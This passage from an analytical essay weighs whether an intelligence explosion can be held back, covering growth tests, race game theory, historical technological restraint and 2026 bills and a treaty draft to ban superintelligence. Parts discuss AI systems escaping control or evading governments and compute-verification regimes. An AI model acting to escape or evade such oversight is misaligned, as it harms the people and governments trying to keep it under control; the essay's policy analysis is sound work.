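Coey (2025) argues that even if cost disease causes total growth to stagnate, large parts of the economy could change radically and living standards could rise greatly. Farming, for example, became far more productive while shrinking as a share of the economy.

### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy is approaching a singularity, meaning a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017; journal version 2021), the main question is again substitution. If cheap information technology can readily replace other inputs, it makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth speeds up even if the technology improves at a constant rate. If it can't, its share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, and the inputs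 that improve slowly dominate the economy.

*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his six tests:

- Productivity growth should accelerate, but it was slowing.
- Capital's share of income should approach 100%. It was rising by only about half a percentage point a year.
- Capital should become very cheap, but apart from computers its price was falling slowly.
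- The stock of capital should grow relative to output. It was shrinking slightly.
- Information technology should make up most of the capital stock. Its share was rising, but would take more than a century to dominate.
- Wages should grow faster and faster, but their growth was slowing.

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that four of the six measures had moved opposite to the model's predictions.

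Nobody seems to have repeated the whole set of tests with recent data, but Jones and Tonetti's figures allow a partial update. Capital's share of income in American business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, and at that pace would take almost another 150 years to reach 100%. The boom in data centres has probably changed the result of the information-technology test more than the results of the others.

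The tests are better evidence about the past than about how much warning there would be before an explosion. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates while capital's share stays near 36%, because better machines lower the share as fast as automation raises it. In their slower scenario, an economy heading for an explosion and one heading for stagnation look the same for 75 years. Simple extrapolation is also a poor way to predict a process that speeds up. Nordhaus's results are evidence against the view, which few people held, that the explosion was already visible in the economy of the 2010s.

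### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations change slowly. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. Replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor achieved little. The large gains came only after owners rearranged their factories around many small motors. Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. In their November 2026 article with Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor and Narayanan still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms the economy, although they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

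This argument is convincing for hospitals and factories, but much less so for AI companies. A company that builds a better model can use it the same day, without persuading a customer or a regulator. At Anthropic, Claude already writes most of the new code. An intelligence explosion could in principle happen inside a few such companies while most other workplaces carried on much as before.

Slow adoption could still hold back an explosion by reducing investment. If customers find little use for each new model, revenue disappoints, investors lose patience and companies buy fewer chips. There was no sign of this in late 2026. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply and that the number of people who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled. Slow physical research could also hold back an explosion that needed new kinds of chip. Epoch AI predicts in *AI in 2030* that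 physical work in science will advance less than digital work by 2030.

Economic growth is therefore a poor guide to whether an explosion is under way. By Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ = 0.5, infinite productivity in an industry that accounts for 1% of costs would raise output by about 1%, which an ordinary recession could hide. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, but the groups are also partly discussing different events. Vinge's Singularity requires minds more intelligent than any human's, and such minds could exist for years before most people's incomes changed much.

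Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that although weak links delay the benefits of AI, they may bring its risks sooner, because damage to a single essential link can do great harm. For example, an AI system that was superhuman only at software could not run the whole economy, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

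## Does competition make it impossible to hold back?

Shortages of chips or electricity slow every AI company, whether or not it wants to slow down. Deliberate restraint is harder because somebody has to choose it. Vinge thought competition would always defeat such restraint because a ban would only let someone else develop the technology first.

### What Vinge's argument assumes

Vinge gave this argument in two sentences. Written out, it needs at least four premises:

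1. Each advance in automation gives whoever has it a large advantage over whoever doesn't.
2. More than one party is able to make the advance.
3. A party that holds back cannot stop the others, by agreement or by force.
4. At least one of the others will go ahead, however much it fears the result.

If all four are true, a ban affects who makes an advance but not whether anyone makes it.

The first premise is about ordinary steps in automation. Vinge thought a superhuman machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he listed human extinction among the possible results. He did not claim that such a machine would benefit whoever built it. His argument therefore works best if nobody can tell which step is the dangerous one. He expected this, and imagined researchers setting off the Singularity while believing they were only adjusting some parameters. If people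 could recognise the dangerous step in advance, the fourth premise would be much harder to defend.

Nick Bostrom made a more cautious claim in his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture sets no date, so even a ban that lasted three centuries would be consistent with it. Someone could therefore accept it and still think Vinge was wrong about what a ban can achieve.

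The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that when one group adopts a technology that helps it win wars or markets, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. His argument supports a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Sociologists had mostly rejected that view because, when they looked closely at how an invention developed, they found people making choices. Dafoe argued that both sides can be right at different scales. People had real choices about the design of the bicycle, for example, even if competition limits what whole societies can refuse to adopt. Dafoe, who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that technology only opens the door and "it's military economic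 competition that forces us through."

Competition pushes rivals to adopt a technology only where the competition is strong and the technology helps to win it. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years while the country was at peace and largely closed to foreigners. They bought modern guns in large numbers only after American warships arrived in 1853.

Some people in AI go further than Dafoe. The start-up Mechanize, which wants to automate the whole economy, published an essay called *The future of AI is already written*. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can still influence which technologies come first. He also implies that determinism is a convenient excuse, which may well be right but doesn't show that determinism is false.

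The legal scholar Matthijs Maas looks for evidence in premodern societies that developed along unusual lines, such as Cahokia in North America, which became large and hierarchical without writing. In *No True Scotland* he warns that people who dismiss all such cases make determinism impossible to refute. The cases count against the idea that technology can follow only one path, but they are less useful for judging Vinge's claim, because few of these societies had rivals who could copy an advance within months.

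### The race as a game

Vinge's argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed.

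Countries could still hold back if they face the choice to race repeatedly. If each would respond to a betrayal by racing in every later round, restraint is stable as long as a payoff in the next round is worth at least a third as much as the same payoff now. But this threat would not deter a country if the first to build superintelligence wins for good, because there would be no later rounds.

Now suppose racing is dangerous. If either country races, both suffer an expected loss of 2, for example from a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 20.

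| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B slows, A now does better by slowing too, so neither country has a reason to abandon mutual restraint. But if B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by slowing, because it faces the danger either way and only racing gives it a chance at the prize. Mutual racing is therefore also stable, and the countries could end up in either situation.

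The change depends on the size of the expected loss, L. Racing alone has a payoff of 4 − L, which is less than 3 only if L is greater than 1. If L is 0.5, the original dilemma remains. Both countries must also believe that L is greater than 1. If B's leaders think it is 0.5, they will race whatever A does, and A will race too if it knows this. Even if B's leaders are as frightened as A's, A will race if it wrongly thinks they are not.

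How sure must A be that B will slow? Let q be the probability that A gives to it. A's expected payoff is 3q − L(1 − q) if it slows and 3q + 1 − L if it races, so slowing is better when:

q > 1/L

A must be more than 80% sure of B if the loss is 1.25, more than 50% sure if it is 2, and more than 10% sure if it is 10.

Verification therefore matters in the dangerous version of the dilemma, where proof that B is slowing is enough for A to slow down too. In the original, A would race anyway. A company head who argues in public for slowing down, as Amodei did in 2026, gives rivals some evidence of what he believes but little evidence of what his company is doing. The problem gets worse with more rivals. If each of five others independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is only 59%.

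In this game, deadly fear of the race means a large L. If every government felt that fear and knew that the others did too, even a modest chance that the others would hold back would make it sensible to do the same. Vinge supposed that every government was in deadly fear, yet concluded that they would race anyway. His conclusion fits governments that fear losing the race more than the race itself.

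Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses similar games to argue that people too readily assume they are in an arms race. Katja Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In her basic arms race, a player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that everything is destroyed if anyone builds, in which case each player loses ten units and there is nothing to win. If that chance is 50%, each player does best by doing whatever the other does.

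With the same payoffs, racing is always better if the chance is below 45% and never better if it is above 90%. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and the lower threshold is very sensitive to them. If destruction meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, that threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%.

### Racing with more or less care

Developers can also choose how carefully to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this choice as follows:

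1. There are n teams. Each has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. If μ is small, ability varies little and cutting precautions is an effective way to win.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

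If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the probability of disaster in equilibrium is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With μ = 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
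| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these examples, more teams and more enmity between them increase the danger. More information also increases it, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions.

This is consistent with the case for verification, which depends on knowing a rival's conduct rather than its ability. Inspectors who confirm that a rival is keeping its promise make restraint safer. If they also reveal that the rival is only a month behind, they may set off a rush to develop AI faster. Ideally, an AI treaty would let countries check one another's conduct without learning how advanced one another's AI is, but that will be difficult if the same computer records reveal both.

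Armstrong and colleagues assume that someone always builds the AI, so their model cannot show whether a race is avoidable. It is more useful for judging what would make a race less dangerous, and they suggest merging teams and building trust between them.

Grace built a model in which part of each player's safety work also helps the other player. In one example, the rival devotes everything to capability. The player's best choice is then to devote everything to safety, even though this gives up any chance of winning, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival, who is now certain to win. Grace acknowledges that small changes in the numbers can reverse this result, but the example still contradicts the idea that competitors always do best by going faster.

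### Five technologies that people have held back from

Vinge's fourth premise is also a claim about behaviour, and people have faced comparable choices before. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would fall mainly on others. This excludes technologies that were merely unprofitable. Some of the five cases below only partly meet this definition.

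| Technology | Expected payoff | Who held back, and for how long | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small | Almost everyone, for 30 years | Restraint, with little to resist |
| Germline editing | Modest now, perhaps large later | Almost everyone, for over a decade, with one known violation | Restraint |
| Supersonic airliners | A few hours saved on long flights | The United States from 1971, all airlines from 2003 | Poor economics |
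| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year for a large country | Italy since 1987, Germany since 2011, the United States in part since the late 1970s | Restraint, which also worsened the economics |
| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing, but doubtful use in battle | The United States since 1969, most states since 1975, but not the Soviet Union | Restraint, helped by low military value |

Cloning a person is probably feasible. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Yet nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, even in the United States, which has no federal ban. Dolly was the only success from 277 attempts, and a similar failure rate in people would be horrifying. A cloned child would also give a country no advantage over its rivals, so cloning is a poor test of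 Vinge's claim, which concerns technologies that provide such an advantage.

Germline editing means changing the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Vinge's argument would lead us to expect such an attempt. But a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and no government took up his work to get ahead of its rivals.

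Grace considers human genetic modification a notable case because it could make countries more competitive, yet they have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement. The incentive has been weaker than that suggests, because parents can already avoid most inherited diseases by testing embryos, and raising intelligence would require changing many genes that each have a tiny effect. A country would also wait at least twenty years for the benefit. This restraint may not last, since American start-ups began raising money in 2025 for research on editing embryos.

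In the 1960s the American government funded a supersonic airliner, partly because Britain, France and the Soviet Union were developing their own. Congress ended the funding in 1971 after a campaign about cost, noise and damage to the atmosphere. The other countries were then the first to put supersonic airliners into service, as Vinge's argument implies, but they lost money. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

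American regulators banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, and President Trump ordered an end to the ban in 2025. The ban hurt the supersonic travel business by closing many routes. But Concorde also struggled to make money over the Atlantic, where the ban did not apply, so supersonic travel failed mostly for economic reasons.

**Nuclear power.** Italy closed all its reactors by 1990 after a referendum, and 94% of voters rejected new ones in 2011. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident and shut the last one in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), closing half of Germany's reactors cost about $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage, and air pollution from the replacement power caused about 1,100 early deaths a year. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion.

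The United States never banned nuclear power, but American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts attributes much of the increase to stricter and constantly changing safety rules. Restraint therefore helped make nuclear power uneconomical. At South Korean building costs, replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity might have saved $16 billion a year. Replacing gas would have saved almost nothing, so cheap gas now explains part of the reluctance to build reactors.

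France, by contrast, gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Germany's choice cost its consumers money, but French reactors never threatened German independence, so the competition that Dafoe describes was weak. Restraint on nuclear power has also begun to weaken as electricity becomes more valuable. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart.

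President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66. Russia admitted the violation only in 1992.

The treaty had no inspections. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the main Soviet organisation, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped. In the game's terms, they thought q was close to zero, and nothing in the treaty could raise it. Vinge's argument fits this case insofar as a competitor carried on. But the Soviet Union gained no visible advantage, and its cheating did not lead the United States to resume. The Americans could hold back because they had nuclear weapons,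 and because germs are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the side that uses them.

### How common is restraint?

*Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many more cases than these five, including radiological weapons, weather control and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

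Maas thinks people underestimate how often this happens. Weapons that arms control failed to stop are better remembered than weapons that were never built, and people tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. Both biases are probably real, but a list of abandoned projects is also biased, because many of them were bad ideas. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were dangerous and very expensive. Maas finds that cost, infighting and politics explain many cases, and that concern about risk explains only a few.

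The largest payoff in AI Impacts' studies would come from geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Large countries have not done it, in part because opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has prevented the research needed to find out whether it is safe.

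Rules have also held back valuable medical research. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year. During the covid pandemic, Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that these vaccines were less effective than Western ones, because the best medical research was still in the West.

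A technology can go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace infers that economic forces are weaker than people think. They are evidently weaker than Vinge's first premise suggests, at least where nobody has yet demonstrated the benefit. Once a company has shown that an AI system is profitable, others will not overlook it in the same way.

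### What made restraint last?

Holding back was easiest when the technology would have given rivals little power. A country that goes without cloning or nuclear reactors gives other countries no advantage they can use against it. AI is different because a rival could use it to win wars and markets, and perhaps to build even better AI.

According to Maas, restraint was also easier because development would take a long time, the reward was uncertain, and there was nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each new model, so a halt would cost them revenue immediately.

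Strong norms also mattered, especially when backed by law. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, suggests that if Pfizer had defied regulators and deliberately infected volunteers with covid, it might not have survived as a company. Regulators also had a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Building powerful AI does not yet carry a similar stigma. The norm against geoengineering took hold early, in a small research community, whereas AI already has a huge research community whose careers depend on it. Even the geoengineering norm weakened quickly. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published on the subject in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

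Reactors are hard to hide, but laboratories for biological weapons look much like legitimate ones, which made the Soviet violation possible. AI falls somewhere in between. The largest data centres are easy to spot, but Korzekwa points out that it may be hard to tell whether one is training an AI system or updating a search engine. AI also depends on chips from very few manufacturers, which gives governments a means of control they never had over germs.

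Limits on the use of a technology can slow its development. When countries stopped building reactors, engineers lost the chance to learn how to make them cheaper. Such limits would slow AI less, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it.

Even partial limits on nuclear power could help, since closing half of a country's reactors removes roughly half of the risk. But a single superintelligent system might endanger everyone. If so, Korzekwa warns, limits on AI that worked as well as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

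The prospects for restraint in AI are better than these precedents suggest in one respect. Most of AI Impacts' cases required people to give up a benefit for the sake of others, but an AI system that escaped control would harm its builders too. Grace observes that nobody needs a treaty against eating sand, because eating it is in almost nobody's interest. If building superintelligence were as plainly harmful to the builder, good information might be enough to prevent it. But AI developers disagree about how dangerous it would be, and that disagreement may be impossible to settle in advance, however much information they have.

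### Is AI too valuable to give up?

One objection is that AI is worth more than any of these technologies. In Korzekwa's 2023 comparison, the benefits forgone in the historical cases were worth hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, while annual funding for AI was around $100 billion. Five companies have since committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, so the comparison no longer supports the case for restraint.

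The total value also matters less than who receives it. The benefits of a cooler climate or cleaner air go to everyone, so no company had much reason to fight for them. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies keep much more of the value they create, and armies can use AI directly.

None of these cases combines large private profits with decisive military value. Nuclear weapons had the military value, and both superpowers built thousands of them. Most countries that gave up nuclear programmes were weaker states, and some relied on a nuclear-armed ally. The superpowers' build-up is the best historical support for Vinge's argument, because their restraint would have mattered most.

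In the game, the larger the payoff from racing alone, the larger the expected loss must be for mutual restraint to be stable. If that payoff were 10 instead of 4, the expected loss would have to exceed 7. The danger of AI may well grow along with its value, since a system able to win a war would also be harder to control. But leaders see more of what AI can do for them with each new model, and they might not get convincing evidence of the danger until someone has built a machine that nobody can stop.

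## Can governments prohibit or slow it?

Vinge's only example of a ban on thinking machines came from a novel. By autumn 2026, legislators in Washington and London had proposed such bans, and researchers had drafted a treaty. No country had banned superintelligence, but the United States had briefly taken two leading AI models off the market.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a later American bill, quotes the letter's demand that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. The companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

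The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Unlike the 2023 letter, which set only a minimum length for its pause, the statement tied the end of the ban to these conditions rather than to a date. The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks.

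Legislators soon took up the idea. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI at the request of the Labour peer Lord Hunt (Hansard, 2026). In March Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed safety laws. In September he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to do so.

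### The American bill

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise what their bill would do. Greg Casar is a Democratic congressman from Texas.

- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.
- The agency would monitor the most capable systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.
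- Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.
- The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government.

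The first definition is much broader than the usual meaning of the word, because a system only has to match people to meet it. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that some models on sale in late 2026 already qualify. The second is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely and fully test whether a machine could overthrow a government. Regulators would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as skill at hacking.

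Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, contrasts the bill with the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced by one Democrat and one Republican, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents.

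### The British bill

On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill written by the campaign group ControlAI. The group's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. A system counts if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

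Since that might become clear only when it was too late, the draft also covers three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources.** Large suppliers of compute would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, what for.
- **Skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against making AI systems materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technologies.
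- **Accelerants.** It would be a crime to try to automate AI research so that machines set its direction or methods without a person's prior approval at each important stage.

The rule on accelerants is aimed directly at an intelligence explosion. It would still let a company use thousands of AI agents for research if a person approved each stage in advance, and the draft does not specify how carefully that person must review each stage. A company whose staff approved whatever the agents proposed could comply with the wording while the feedback loop ran almost as fast as before.

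The rule on skills is harder to evade, but it would catch much ordinary development. Better programming ability tends to bring better hacking ability, so a company could break the law by improving a general-purpose model. Individuals convicted of the main offences could face life imprisonment. Companies could face penalties of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater, and courts would normally order the model destroyed.

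More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter in support, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but the bill is very unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely succeed because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government also opposes it, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers are exploring narrower measures on national security.

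A ban in one country would leave companies elsewhere free to continue. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, also worries that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). That is a strong argument against relying on British law alone. Supporters of the bill see it as a first step towards a treaty, which they want Britain to seek during its G20 presidency in 2027.

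### How a treaty could work

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Aaron Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would keep existing AI applications but stop the development of more dangerous ones.

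The draft limits the total computation used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed under monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to the further training of an existing model. These restrictions are severe, since GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2022, twenty times the ban's limit for new models. Existing laws set higher thresholds and impose duties on developers who exceed them, rather than limiting training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so its developer must assess the dangers and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires safety disclosures from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

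Verification under the MIRI draft would work roughly as follows:

1. Each country finds and registers every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip released in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
2. Owners move those chips into declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor them.
3. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to their owners, so that none disappear on the way.
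4. They check that the chips in each facility are doing permitted work, such as running existing models.
5. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for hidden sites, and members can demand an inspection of a suspicious one.

Under the draft agreement, a country that broke the rules, or refused to join and pursued superintelligence, would face trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack its data centres. Vinge assumes that a country that holds back cannot stop the others by agreement or by force, while the draft is meant to stop them by both means. But bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, so the threat is much more credible against small states than against either of the two leading powers.

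### Why control chips?

The supply of AI chips has other bottlenecks besides TSMC. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced processors, and three companies supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore count most new AI chips before anyone could hide them.

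Chips that have already left the factories are harder to count. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If each was as powerful as an H100 and ran at 40% of its maximum speed, 140,000 chips could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about five hours.

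Smugglers succeeded when sellers did not have to report where each chip ended up, so a registry would probably work better. But China also makes its own AI chips, and an agreement without inspections in China would miss them.

### How better algorithms erode a limit

A cluster of 16 H100s, again running at 40% of maximum speed, would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so MIRI can leave such small clusters unregistered. But the limit is on computation, and better algorithms let developers get the same ability with less computation.

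Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Suppose a model that is too dangerous to permit takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The ban keeps developers a factor of 100 below that, which is 6.6 halvings:

6.6 × 8 months ≈ 53 months

After about four and a half years, or plausibly anywhere from under three to almost eight, someone could train an equally capable model without exceeding 10²⁴ operations. Progress may have sped up since 2024. Roodman and Bye more recently put the fall in the price of a given ability at 13-fold a year, but that figure includes cheaper chips and concerns running models rather than training them. If the computation needed for training fell that quickly, the margin would last only about 22 months.

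Regulators could lower the limit to keep pace, but at the eight-month rate they would have to reduce it to 10²² operations after those 53 months. Sixteen H100s can perform that many in 18 days, so an offender would then need only a spare room and a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of equipment.

For this reason, the MIRI draft also prohibits research that would make dangerous AI cheaper to develop. Inspectors would have to monitor chips and also interview researchers and protect those who report violations. This is the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors can't detect a new idea by its size or electricity use. Still, the limits on chips would also slow the search for better algorithms, to the extent that it needs large experiments. A ban would probably work best in its first few years and become steadily harder to enforce. MIRI's researchers concede that technical advances could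 weaken their agreement, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### What governments have done

By December 2026, governments had said a great deal about controlling advanced AI, but they had imposed few binding rules on its developers and none that limited how capable a model could be.

| Action in 2026 | What it does | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June | Asks for access to leading models up to 30 days before release | No |
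| US export-control action, 12 June | Made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July | Yes |
| 22-country declaration, 21 September | States that AI must stay under human control | No |
| US-China incident hotline, September | Gives the two governments a channel for reporting incidents | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Advocates outside evaluators inside companies | No |
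| British guardrails, 30 November | Proposes principles for a G20 agreement | No |
| US National Security Agency request, reported in December | Asks OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research | No |

The US executive order issued in June describes its framework as voluntary and states that it does not require licensing. But the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare therefore called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in October. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of it.

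The export-control action is good evidence that a government can quickly stop a leading company from offering a model. It is much weaker evidence that governments can prevent an intelligence explosion, because the restriction lasted 19 days and withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its developer from training the next one.

In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research because other countries and laboratories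 could make the same discoveries, an argument Vinge made more broadly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the hotline and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He writes that the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Outside evaluation and the hotline don't slow development by themselves, but evaluators could tell a government how fast automated research is moving, which it would need to know before setting a limit. The hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

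Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, found that the government had not introduced such a law by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act had given ministers powers to regulate AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation and a single AI regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

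Prime Minister Andy Burnham changed his tone on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that the AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, had written to him the day before. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It was also uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

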